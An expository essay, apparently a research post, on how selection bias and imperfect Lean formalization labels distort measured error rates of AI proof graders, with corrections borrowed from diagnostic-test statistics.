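Missing definitions can keep a theorem out of Lean even when its proof is not especially long or hard, and a very hard theorem can be easy to state. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page paper by an OpenAI model which proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The theorem takes nine lines to state in Lean because Mathlib already defines the function. Stating the Hodge conjecture requires more than 10,000 lines of new code.

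People who build benchmarks often choose problems that existing libraries support. For its public leaderboard for AI formalization, the Lean project asks for hard problems that need little beyond Mathlib's existing definitions, with perhaps a page of extra setup. This is sensible for comparing theorem provers, but a grader scored on such problems is tested on little mathematics that Mathlib lacks. Mathlib mostly covers established material, which also appears often in language models' training data. Model graders may therefore do worse on newer concepts than their scores suggest, though this too is a conjecture.

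Coverage also falls as the mathematics gets more advanced. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, tested translators on undergraduate exercises and on RLM25, which contains 619 research-level statements from six formalization projects. The best methods translated up to 45.1% of the undergraduate statements correctly, but struggled with the research-level ones unless they were given the surrounding context. Translators have improved a great deal since then. RLM25 is also a selected sample, because all its statements come from mathematics that somebody had already chosen to formalize.

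Long proofs drop out more often than short ones. At the 95% success rate per step assumed earlier, 77% of 5-step proofs get through the pipeline but only 13% of 40-step proofs do. Suppose a grader misjudges 10% of the short proofs and 30% of the long ones. Its error rate is 20% on an equal mix of short and long proofs, but about 13% on the labelled proofs, because most of those are short.

Proof length can also become correlated with the label. A proof is labelled "valid" only if every step is formalized and verified, but "invalid" if a single step is refuted. Long valid proofs will therefore drop out of the test set more often than long invalid ones, and a grader that tends to reject long proofs will look more accurate than it is. Researchers can check for this by comparing the lengths of the valid and invalid proofs that remain.

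How a proof is argued also affects whether it gets formalized. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, describes a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's proof about sphere packing. One part of the proof relied on technical results that could have taken a long time to formalize, so the team found a more direct argument for the same claim. Lee calls some proofs "formalization-friendly". In a labelling pipeline, that replacement would prove the theorem but leave Viazovska's own argument without a label. If technical or terse arguments are also harder to grade, which seems likely, leaving them out raises a grader's measured accuracy.

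Leaving out some kinds of error can bias the measured false accept rate in two opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Lean can refute a false step but not a true step with a bad justification, so a test set may contain too few of these gaps. Graders probably overlook gaps more easily than false calculations, so the measured rate would be too low. Other invalid proofs drop out because they make no sense in Lean, such as those that multiply matrices of mismatched sizes. Graders should catch most of these, so losing them would make the rate too high.

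The effect of mathematical field is even less clear, and it may differ between people and models. Algebra proofs often consist of calculations that a language model can redo, while topology proofs may appeal to a picture. A specialist might see at once that a topological argument works but lose concentration halfway through the algebra. If so, a test set of mostly algebra would favour models over people.

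### What LeanPRM contains

LeanPRM shows such selection in practice. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started with about 17,800 theorems and obtained a labelled proof for 13,940 of them. They lost the rest for reasons that included ill-posed statements, malformed output and prose that disagreed with the code. They then removed duplicates, empty proofs and proofs whose wording gave away the label, which left 13,007.

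The last filter removed the 2,373 attempts with formalization errors. Most of their failing steps were probably sound, so many of these proofs may have been valid. The remaining valid proofs are those whose Lean code compiled on the first attempt or after one small patch. If they are also easier to follow than the valid proofs that were removed, the benchmark understates every grader's false reject rate.

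Two collections supply 98% of the proofs that survived.

| Source of the theorem | Correct proofs | Incorrect proofs | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath-LEAN | 1,334 | 3,978 | 75% |
| Lean-Workbook | 4,787 | 284 | 6% |
| Pythagoras | 230 | 1 | under 1% |
| Herald | 13 | 1 | 7% |
| ProofNet | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between the first two rows comes largely from how the researchers chose the theorems. They took NuminaMath problems that another model, Gemini Flash-Lite, had rated as hard, but they sampled Lean-Workbook by type of statement, without rating difficulty. The model that wrote the proofs failed much more often on the hard problems.

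As a result, a theorem's source strongly predicts whether its proof is labeled correct. Someone who called every NuminaMath proof incorrect and every other proof correct would be right about 9,014 of the 10,634 proofs (85%). Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues guarded against this when they trained their own graders. Within each source, they repeated proofs with the rarer verdict until both verdicts were equally common, so a grader could gain nothing by recognizing the source.

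That step doesn't change the benchmark. If the benchmark has the same mix of sources as the corpus, about 93 of its 100 incorrect proofs are for NuminaMath theorems and about 75 of its 100 correct ones are for Lean-Workbook theorems. The commercial models couldn't have learned this pattern from their prompt, but a grader that is generally more suspicious of hard competition problems would still benefit from it.

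The two error rates are also measured on different mathematics. Suppose that a grader wrongly rejects 4% of valid Lean-Workbook proofs and 20% of valid NuminaMath proofs. If three quarters of the valid proofs are from Lean-Workbook, its measured false reject rate is about 8%. Suppose also that its false accept rate is 15%, measured almost entirely on NuminaMath proofs. On the hard NuminaMath problems, the grader is then more likely to reject a valid proof than to accept an invalid one, but anyone comparing 8% with 15% would conclude that it is too lenient.

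LeanPRM is also narrow in field and level. Its theorems are mainly about algebra, inequalities, number theory and the existence of particular objects, with some calculus and combinatorics. ProofNet, the collection of undergraduate exercises, supplied six proofs, all correct. Another source, FormalQualBench, supplied theorem statements but none of the proofs that remain in the dataset. A score on LeanPRM-Bench therefore gives almost no evidence of how well a model grades university mathematics.

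The range of errors is also narrow, because Claude models wrote all the proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's mistakes may not cover everything a grader should detect. A grader could be good at catching Claude's mistakes and still miss those that students or other models typically make.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

A much larger example of selection comes from research mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the release included Lean formalizations of many of the proofs, and OpenAI planned to add more as it obtained them.

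The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Kevin Buzzard points out on Xena that none of the three had Lean code.

Published figures for the formalized share of the release range from about a third to 45%:

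- Buzzard writes that around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. Later in the same post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code.
- Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. This is about 303 if they mean papers, but only 156 if they mean problems.
- Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that about a third of the results had formal proofs.

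These figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Having some Lean code is a weaker requirement than having a complete certificate, and several papers can deal with one problem. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, groups related papers into families and puts a Lean badge on each family with a formalization, which can confuse a count. For example, the family on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well algorithms can approximate hard problems, has a badge. But it also contains separate papers on Max-Cut and Vertex Cover, and the badge doesn't show that each of them has been formalized in Lean.

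Quanta's lower figure of a third may leave out code that misses a paper's main result, though this is only a guess. Buzzard put about 38 of the 290 theorems in that category, which leaves about 252, or 35% of 722. For measuring graders, 35% is the most useful figure because a referee judges whether the main result holds.

The pattern of withdrawals is weak evidence that the formalized papers are more reliable. If 55% of the papers had no Lean code, three unrelated errors would all fall among them about 17% of the time by chance. These three withdrawals, however, had a single cause. One error in a randomly chosen paper has a 55% chance of being in an unformalized one, and papers that depend on it may well be unformalized for the same reasons.

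There is better reason to expect more errors in the unformalized papers. A sign error normally makes a faithful Lean proof fail, so any serious attempt at formalization should expose or repair it. If OpenAI tried to formalize every paper, the faulty ones would be more likely to end up without code. But a paper can also lack code because Mathlib lacks the definitions or because nobody has finished the work. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is about Weil classes, which are studied in connection with the Hodge conjecture, and missing definitions in that area could alone explain why it has no Lean version.

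The withdrawals don't give an error rate for unformalized work either. Three out of roughly 400 is less than 1%, but this counts only errors that somebody had found. Leech and colleagues also mention 14 other proofs that needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Specialists can take months to read a single long paper, so a paper that OpenAI has not withdrawn may just be unchecked.

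The release still illustrates what formal labels can miss. A grader that accepted all 722 papers would agree with every formal label, because a completed Lean proof can only produce the label "valid". Its three known false accepts would not count, because all three papers are outside the formal sample. Successfully formalized papers can reveal false rejects, but measuring false accepts also requires papers that researchers know to be wrong.

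OpenAI had also filtered the proofs before outsiders could grade them. According to Leech and colleagues, the 372 problems are those that the model reported solving, fully or in part, out of about 4,000 that it tried. A grader used inside the company would also have had to judge the failed attempts, which probably contain most of the invalid proofs.

### How fast the boundary is moving

Pipelines may leave out different mathematics next year than they do today. The times in the first two rows of this table come from Lee, and the others come from Quanta Magazine.

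| Formalization | Who did the work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, published in 2017 | More than 20 people | About 10 years |
| Peter Scholze's theorem, completed in July 2022 | More than 20 people | 19 months |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | A swarm of AI agents | 11 days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, November 2026 | A swarm of AI agents | 30 hours |

The theorems differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. The time fell by almost 90% between them, in about two months.

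Formalization has since extended to whole areas of mathematics. Besides the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom announced formalizations in November 2026 of the Weil conjectures, the first seven chapters of a textbook on cluster algebras, and the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry. By November 10 there was also a formal proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which says that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott had announced a proof in 2013, but the first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages.

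Mathematicians who are not Lean specialists can also formalize ordinary papers. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026), Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor give a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from Mathlib. They no longer need most of the special workflows they used in February and March, and they expect much of the guide to be out of date within a few months.

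A paper that depends on results from other papers is not self-contained, so somebody has to formalize those results too or assume them as axioms. For example, OpenAI's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether equations have solutions, depends on two other new results from the same release. Specialists routinely read and cite such chains of papers, so a sample limited to self-contained papers is not typical of what a referee sees.

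For theorems that need many new definitions, reading the Lean statement may now be a greater obstacle than formalizing the proof. Liehr and colleagues say that models can produce one-off verifications of very deep results almost on their own. To practise spotting mistranslations, they had a model write two Lean versions of a theorem, one subtly wrong, and tried to find the error.

Large formalizations also don't directly provide labels for graders. Axiom reports that its work on finite simple groups found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The formal theorem is proved, but a referee who objected to one of those 96 passages would have been right. A project that publishes a list of such errors provides useful test cases for graders, while one that corrects them without recording them makes silent repairs.

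Scores from different years are hard to compare because the set of proofs that can be formalized changes. As pipelines improve, longer and more technical proofs will receive labels, and the same grader's measured accuracy may fall even though its judgement hasn't changed. Researchers should keep an old test set fixed when they compare graders over time, and state the translating model and Mathlib version they used. LeanPRM, released in October 2026, used Lean 4.25.0-rc2, although Lean had reached 4.33.1 by August. A newer library might have let it keep some of the proofs it lost.

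### Measuring what the labels miss

The simplest remedy is to report coverage and error rates separately for each field. Suppose that a grader judges 100 proofs in algebra and 100 in topology:

| Field | Proofs | Labelled proofs | Grader's mistakes on labelled proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 100 | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Topology | 100 | 20 | 5 (25%) |

Algebra makes up 80% of the labelled proofs but only half of the original set. Pooling the labelled proofs gives 13 mistakes in 100, and weighting each field by its share of the original set raises the estimate from 13% to 17.5%. The coverage figures also show that the result for topology is based on only 20 proofs.

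Researchers can do the same with length, level and source. LeanPRM has enough NuminaMath proofs to draw 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones, so both of a grader's error rates would be measured on the same sort of problem. A second set from Lean-Workbook, which has 284 incorrect proofs, would show how much the rates depend on the source. These sets would suit the commercial models, but not the graders trained on LeanPRM, because most of the proofs were in their training data.

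Weighting by field still assumes that the labelled topology proofs resemble the 80 unlabelled ones, and the reasons proofs drop out suggest that they don't. The only way to test this is to check the missing proofs. In the example, the pipeline leaves 100 proofs without a label. Experts could mark a random 40 of them, which would take about 30 hours at QEDBench's 45 minutes per proof. If the grader is wrong about 12 of the 40, or 30%, the estimate for all 200 proofs rises from the original 13% to 21.5%.

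Some of that difference could come from the experts, who may be stricter or more lenient than the formal check about missing justifications. They should therefore also mark some proofs that already have formal labels, without knowing which ones. If they agree with those labels, the higher error rate on the proofs without formal labels is more likely to reflect harder mathematics than a change of standard.

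The expert sample should include proofs that dropped out for each reason. Researchers can record why the pipeline lost each proof, for example because a definition was missing, the translation failed or the search ran out of time, and sample from each group. If nobody has marked any proofs from a group, the results should list that group as unmeasured, so that readers don't assume the grader's score applies to it.

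## How should a grader's error rates be calculated when the formal labels are imperfect?

Researchers should measure the formal pipeline's own error rates and correct the grader's score for them. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades, because doctors often judge a new diagnostic test against an older one that also makes mistakes. Their standard correction works for proofs too, but only if the grader and the pipeline make mistakes independently. Pipelines built from language models can easily violate that assumption.

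### What an imperfect pipeline does to the score

Suppose a grader reads 600 valid and 400 invalid proofs. It wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones and wrongly accepts 20% of the invalid ones. A pipeline then tries to formalize all 1,000. It certifies 70% of the valid proofs and, through silent repair, 5% of the invalid ones. It never refutes a proof, so every other attempt simply fails. If the pipeline's mistakes have nothing to do with the grader's, the proofs divide up like this:

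| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, certified | 399 | 21 | 420 |
| Valid, not certified | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Invalid, certified | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Invalid, not certified | 76 | 304 | 380 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The researchers don't know which proofs are valid, so they cannot see this table. They see only that the grader accepted 403 of the certified proofs and rejected 37, and that it accepted 247 of the others and rejected 313.

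Counting every pipeline failure as "invalid" makes the false accept rate look like 247 out of 560, or 44.1%, more than twice the true rate. Of those 247 supposed false accepts, 171 are valid proofs that the pipeline could not formalize. The false reject rate looks like 37 out of 440, or 8.4%, but 16 of those 37 are invalid proofs that the pipeline repaired.

Dropping the failures doesn't solve the problem, because the 440 remaining proofs are all labeled "valid". With no proofs labeled "invalid", the false accept rate can't be calculated. The false reject rate is still 8.4%.

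A pipeline that also refutes proofs does better. If it refuted 160 of the 400 invalid proofs, and the grader had accepted 20% of those 160, the same share as of all 400, the measured false accept rate would be correct. In practice the measured rate would probably be too low, because Lean cannot refute the gaps in justification that graders tend to overlook.

Mistakes of this size matter to anyone who later relies on the grader. Suppose a new model writes a batch of proofs and the grader accepts half of them. The accepted proofs include false accepts, and some valid proofs are missing, so the share of valid proofs in the batch is:

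(share accepted − false accept rate) / (1 − false accept rate − false reject rate)

This gives 40% with the grader's true error rates, but only 12% with the uncorrected rates of 44.1% and 8.4%. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which is about estimating how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers.

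### Correcting for the pipeline's mistakes

Let a be the share of valid proofs that the pipeline certifies, here 0.70, and let b be the share of invalid proofs that it does not certify, here 0.95. In medicine, these are the sensitivity and specificity of the reference test. Write F=1 for a certified proof and F=0 for a failure, and let g stand for either of the grader's verdicts. If the pipeline's errors are independent of the grader's, then:

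P(g, F=1) = a·P(g, valid) + (1 − b)·P(g, invalid)

P(g, F=0) = (1 − a)·P(g, valid) + b·P(g, invalid)

The top line means that the certified proofs with verdict g are a mixture of valid proofs and repaired invalid ones. The bottom line describes the failures in the same way. The researchers can measure both left-hand sides, and they want P(g, valid). To remove the other unknown, they multiply the top line by b and the bottom line by 1 − b, then subtract. The remaining factor, ab − (1 − a)(1 − b), simplifies to a + b − 1, so:

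P(g, valid) = [b·P(g, F=1) − (1 − b)·P(g, F=0)] / (a + b − 1)

The formula works equally well with numbers of proofs in place of probabilities:

- Valid proofs that the grader accepted: (0.95 × 403 − 0.05 × 247) / 0.65 = 570
- Valid proofs that the grader rejected: (0.95 × 37 − 0.05 × 313) / 0.65 = 30

The false reject rate is therefore 30 out of 600, or 5%. The grader accepted 650 proofs in total, so 80 of them were invalid. That makes the false accept rate 80 out of 400, or 20%, and both rates match the true ones.

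*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) traces this correction to Staquet and colleagues and shows that an earlier one by Gart and Buck is equivalent. It applies the correction to a study of a cell test for precancerous lesions, in which the reference was a biopsy with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91%. The correction raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%.

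### How accurately a and b must be known

The corrected false accept rate depends on a but not b, and the corrected false reject rate depends on b but not a, because each is a ratio of corrected counts in which a + b − 1 cancels. To measure how often a grader accepts bad proofs, researchers therefore need an accurate estimate of how often their pipeline certifies good ones.

The table shows what happens in the example if the researchers have the wrong value for a, which is really 70%.

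| Assumed value of a | Corrected false accept rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | −8% |
| 65% | 9% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 75% | 27% |
| 80% | 33% |

The false reject rate is also sensitive to the researchers' assumptions. It falls from 5% to 0.6% if they assume that b is 90% instead of 95%, and rises to 8.4% if they assume that the pipeline never certifies an invalid proof.

Umemneku Chikere's group found in simulations that the correction can produce impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients have the disease. A negative rate is at least a clear warning, but other impossible values can go unnoticed. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the same correction step by step and works through two examples. In one, the formulas give a specificity of about 101.5%, which Sherwin reports as 1.00.

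To measure a and b, researchers can run the pipeline on a sample of proofs that experts have marked. The sample has to be large. If the pipeline certified 70 of 100 proofs that experts considered valid, the true value of a could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%. In the example, that uncertainty alone means the false accept rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 31%. With 1,000 valid proofs, the false accept rate's range would narrow to about 14% to 24%.

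LeanPRM gives a rough idea of realistic values for a and b. Before the formalization errors were removed, its pool contained 6,370 proofs labelled "correct" and 6,637 labelled "incorrect". In the first audit described earlier, Claude Opus 5 disputed 1 of 52 "correct" labels and found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labelled "incorrect". If Opus 5 was right and these proportions hold for the whole pool, about 9,070 of the proofs were valid, and the pipeline had labelled about 6,250 of them "correct". That makes a about 69% and b about 97%, close to the values in the example. The figure for b is very uncertain because it depends on a single disputed proof.

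Researchers can measure a and b on a sample whose mix of valid and invalid proofs differs from that of the set they want to correct. Lee and colleagues show this for model judges, provided that the judge treats valid answers the same way in both sets and does the same for invalid answers. This condition may not hold for a pipeline. A pipeline that certifies 70% of short algebra proofs will probably certify a smaller share of long ones, and using the same a for both would distort the correction.

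Such mismatches distort the result more when the pipeline is poor, because the correction divides by a + b − 1. In the example, the divisor is 0.65, which magnifies an error in the numerator about one and a half times. If the pipeline certified only 25% of valid proofs, the divisor would be 0.20, which would magnify the error five times. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses the same effect for model judges. It also warns against using one set of measured error rates to compare different models, since a judge may make different mistakes on each model's answers.

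### When the grader decides which proofs to formalize

Formalization costs money, so a team might formalize only the proofs that its grader accepts. To isolate the effect of this choice, suppose the formal check never makes a mistake. The team finds that 570 of the 650 accepted proofs are valid, so about 12% of accepted proofs are invalid. But it doesn't learn how many of the 350 rejected proofs are valid. The false reject rate could be anywhere from 0%, if none of them are valid, to 38%, if all of them are. Over the same range, the false accept rate rises from 19% (80 out of 430) to 100%.

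de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call this partial verification. It is common in medicine, where doctors seldom order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks normal. The researchers can easily miss the problem. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had a bias of this kind that their authors had not recognized.

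The remedy is to check some rejected proofs as well. Suppose the team checks a random half of the accepted proofs and a random tenth of the rejected ones:

| | Total | Checked | Found valid | Found invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 650 | 325 | 285 | 40 |
| Rejected | 350 | 35 | 3 | 32 |

Using only the checked proofs would give a false reject rate of 3 out of 288, or 1%, and a false accept rate of 40 out of 72, or 56%. Both are badly wrong because accepted proofs are heavily overrepresented in the sample. A correction by Begg and Greenes scales each row up to its full size. It doubles the accepted counts (285 correct and 40 incorrect proofs become 570 and 80) and multiplies the rejected counts by ten (3 correct and 32 incorrect proofs become 30 and 320). The false reject rate is then 30 out of 600, or 5%, and the false accept rate is 80 out of 400, or 20%, as before.

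The corrected false reject rate depends heavily on the three valid proofs in the bottom row. If there had by chance been two, the rate would be 3.4%, and with four it would be 6.6%. The plausible range is roughly 1% to 12%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a similar example from cancer screening, in which changing the status of one patient out of 500 raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which only 10% had their diagnosis checked, and the results were about as imprecise as those of a fully checked study of 100 people. A good grader rejects few valid proofs, so measuring its false reject rate requires checking many of its rejections.

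If several graders help decide which proofs to formalize, the team should scale up each combination of verdicts separately. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this extension for three screening tests.

The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that proofs with the same verdict are labeled at random. Formal pipelines usually violate this assumption because valid proofs are easier to label than invalid ones. Suppose a pipeline receives 1,000 proofs and makes no false labels, but labels only 70% of the valid proofs and 40% of the invalid ones, regardless of the grader's verdict. The labeled set contains 420 valid proofs, of which the grader rejected 21, and 160 invalid proofs, of which it accepted 32. The uncorrected error rates, 5% on valid proofs and 20% on invalid ones, are exactly right. The Begg–Greenes correction would change them to 7.6% and 13.8%.

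The correction therefore improves the estimates when the grader's verdict determines which proofs get a label, but makes them worse when the proofs' validity does. The labelled proofs alone aren't enough to tell which case applies, as de Groot and colleagues point out for medical data. The safest design is to randomly sample proofs from each verdict and determine whether every sampled proof is valid, with experts judging those the pipeline can't.

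Experts may apply a different standard from Lean, so results based on the two kinds of label should be reported separately. De Groot's group describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures in which patients with a positive result had an X-ray and most of the others were followed up by telephone. The study combined the results of the two checks as if they were equivalent. But 181 patients with a negative result had been X-rayed anyway, and a correction based on them lowered the test's reliability in ruling out fractures below the 97% that its users wanted.

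### Rechecking only the disagreements

Researchers who distrust their labels may ask an expert to recheck the proofs on which the grader and the label disagree. This saves time but makes the grader look more accurate than it is. In the original example, the grader rejected 37 proofs that the pipeline certified and accepted 247 that the pipeline didn't certify, for a total of 284 disagreements. A perfect expert would find 192 of these proofs valid and 92 invalid. After the corrections, the false accept rate would be 76 out of 405, or 18.8%, and the false reject rate would be 21 out of 595, or 3.5%, both below the true rates.

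This happens because the expert never sees the cases where the grader and the label are both wrong. There are 13 of them in the example: 4 invalid proofs that the grader accepted and the pipeline repaired, and 9 valid proofs that the grader rejected and the pipeline failed to formalize. Statisticians call rechecking only the disagreements "discrepant resolution". The FDA's guidance for makers of diagnostic tests, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), discusses its problems. The guidance allows a better design, in which researchers recheck all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

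If mathematicians regraded only the 26 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench where all four commercial models disagree with the benchmark's label, the models' scores could rise but not fall. They would also need to regrade a random sample of the other 174 proofs, including some of the 128 where all four models agree with the label.

### When the grader and the label share mistakes

Every correction so far assumes that the pipeline's mistakes are independent of the grader's. In the example, the pipeline repairs 20 invalid proofs, of which the grader accepted 4. Suppose instead that the grader accepted all 20, because the translator tends to fix the mistakes that the grader overlooks. The grader still rejects 5% of valid proofs and accepts 20% of invalid ones, and a and b are unchanged, but the correction now puts these rates at 0.9% and 13.8%.

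The grader and the translator can make overlapping errors even if they are unrelated. A grader can easily overlook a wrong sign or a missing transpose, and a translator can easily repair it. A valid proof that is terse or unusual can cause the same bias, since it may be both hard to formalize and likely to be wrongly rejected by the grader. In Umemneku Chikere's simulations, the correction performed poorly whenever the two tests were clearly dependent. The group suggests latent class models, which estimate the error rates of several tests from their patterns of agreement, but the simplest of these also assume independent errors.

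Sharing a model makes the overlap more likely, and LeanPRM relies heavily on Claude models. They wrote all its proofs together with the matching Lean code, one of them (Opus 5) was the only judge in both audits, and three of the four commercial graders are Claude models. If Claude makes the same mistake in the prose and the code, Lean rejects the code, and a Claude grader that overlooks the mistake correctly loses credit. But if the mistake appears only in the prose, Lean accepts the code, and only the reviewing model can detect that the two differ. If the reviewing model and the grader both miss the mistake, the grader gets credit for accepting a faulty proof.

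The audits also influenced which proofs the graders were tested on. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had already chosen the benchmark's proofs when they decided, based on Opus 5's verdicts, to exclude formalization errors. They replaced 30 of the 100 incorrect proofs because the first failure in each was such an error. Opus 5 did not choose the individual proofs, but its verdicts on similar steps determined which classes of failure stayed in the benchmark it was later tested on.

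Researchers should not use an audit by Opus 5 to correct Opus 5's own score. In the running example, if they take the grader's verdicts as the truth when they measure the pipeline, they will conclude that the pipeline certifies 62% of valid proofs (403 of the 650 the grader accepted) and fails to certify 89% of invalid ones (313 of the 350 the grader rejected). With those values for a and b, the corrected false accept and false reject rates are both exactly zero. The same would happen with any grader that agreed with the pipeline more often than chance, however bad the grader was.

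The published scores don't reveal a clear family advantage. The table compares the average of the three Claude models with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | Source of labels | Claude average | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | Lean | 76.8 | 75.3 |
| Hard2Verify | People | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| IMO-GradingBench | People | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| ProcessBench | People | 84.7 | 79.8 |

The Claude models do slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the formal labels and slightly worse on two of the human-labelled benchmarks, which would fit the formal labels slightly favouring them. But their largest lead is on ProcessBench, where neither Lean nor Claude supplied the labels. The comparison also can't detect mistakes that all four models share.

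Using a different model family for the audit helps, but probably not enough. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was about as informative as two independent judges and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, versus an average of 0.24 between different models, so changing the model reduced the correlation by roughly a third.

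These experiments did not involve proofs. The kernel is also not a language model, so mistakes in the formal labels should overlap less with a grader's mistakes than another model's would. But the parts of the pipeline that read prose are language models, and they may make the same mistakes as the grader. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Sonnet 5 as a third judge of faithfulness, and it agreed with the verdicts based on GPT-5.2 and Gemini on 89% of the agent's translations. This agreement is reassuring only if the three models don't misread the same theorems. People can test this by auditing a random sample of translations without seeing any model's verdict.

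### What to publish with a grader's score

A reader should be able to repeat the correction and try other assumptions. Researchers should therefore publish:

- The number of proofs for each combination of the grader's verdict and the pipeline's result, with certified, refuted and unresolved proofs counted separately. In the example, these are the four numbers 403, 37, 247 and 313.
- How they chose the proofs to formalize, and whether anyone's verdict influenced that choice. If they checked only a sample of each verdict, they should give its size.
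- The values of a and b, the number and kind of proofs on which they measured them, and who decided whether those proofs were valid.
- The error rates before and after correction, and how the corrected rates change if a and b are somewhat higher or lower.
- Which models wrote the proofs, translated them, checked the translations, audited the labels and acted as graders.
- Coverage for each field and level of mathematics, since a and b may differ between them.

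The margins of error should include the uncertainty in a and b as well as the uncertainty from the limited number of graded proofs. Lee and colleagues simulated a model judge, with known error rates, marking 1,000 answers, and used another 200 answers to estimate those rates. Ordinary 95% intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. Intervals that corrected for the judge's errors and allowed for the uncertainty in measuring them contained it about 95% of the time.

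If the researchers have not measured a and b, they should report the grader's agreement with the pipeline rather than error rates. The FDA recommends that makers of medical tests report "agreement" when the comparison test is not an accepted reference standard, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. In the example, the researchers would report that the grader accepted 91.6% of the proofs the pipeline certified and rejected 55.9% of those it did not certify.

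## When are expert marks or other references better than formal labels?

The corrections in the previous section treat every proof as either valid or invalid, but a formal label and an expert mark can differ on the same proof without either being wrong. A formal label records whether the proof's steps can be derived in full detail, while an expert mark records whether a competent reader should accept the text and sometimes how much credit it deserves. The better reference therefore depends on what the grader is for.

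### What a mark can record

Ma and colleagues give a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A polynomial P of degree n has no repeated roots and is not zero at 0. For some k smaller than n, every factor of P of degree k with real coefficients has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a root that is not real. The standard solution supposes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction, for up to 7 points:

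1. Reduce the problem to the case n = k + 1. (1 point)
2. Divide P by each of its n linear factors in turn. Each quotient has a zero coefficient in one of n − 2 positions, so two quotients share a position. (2 points)
3. Deduce that dividing P by both of those linear factors leaves a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients. (2 points)
4. Prove that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots. (2 points)

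A student who completes steps 1 to 3 but only states the fact in step 4 earns 5 points. A formal pipeline cannot express that score. The fact is true, so Lean cannot refute it. If the prover fills in the missing argument, the solution is labeled "valid", as if it were complete. If the pipeline forbids the prover from doing so, the solution gets no label, just like a sound proof that the pipeline failed to translate.

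Experts can also accept less detail than Lean needs. For QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues used a marking standard that allows implicit steps that are trivial to a specialist. In complex analysis, where experts often skip routine steps in standard integrals, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked proofs 0.14 and 0.15 points lower than the experts did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under a labelling rule that treats every unjustified step as an error, the models' lower marks could have looked accurate.

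Some requirements on a proof have nothing to do with its validity. The instructions for human annotators in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) require a proof to follow any restriction the problem places on method. If an exam problem requires induction, a proof by another method can pass Lean's check and still not meet the requirement.

### How reliable expert marks are

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges mark 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. Two judges marked about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

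(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them. If judges tend to overlook the same errors, the true rate is higher.

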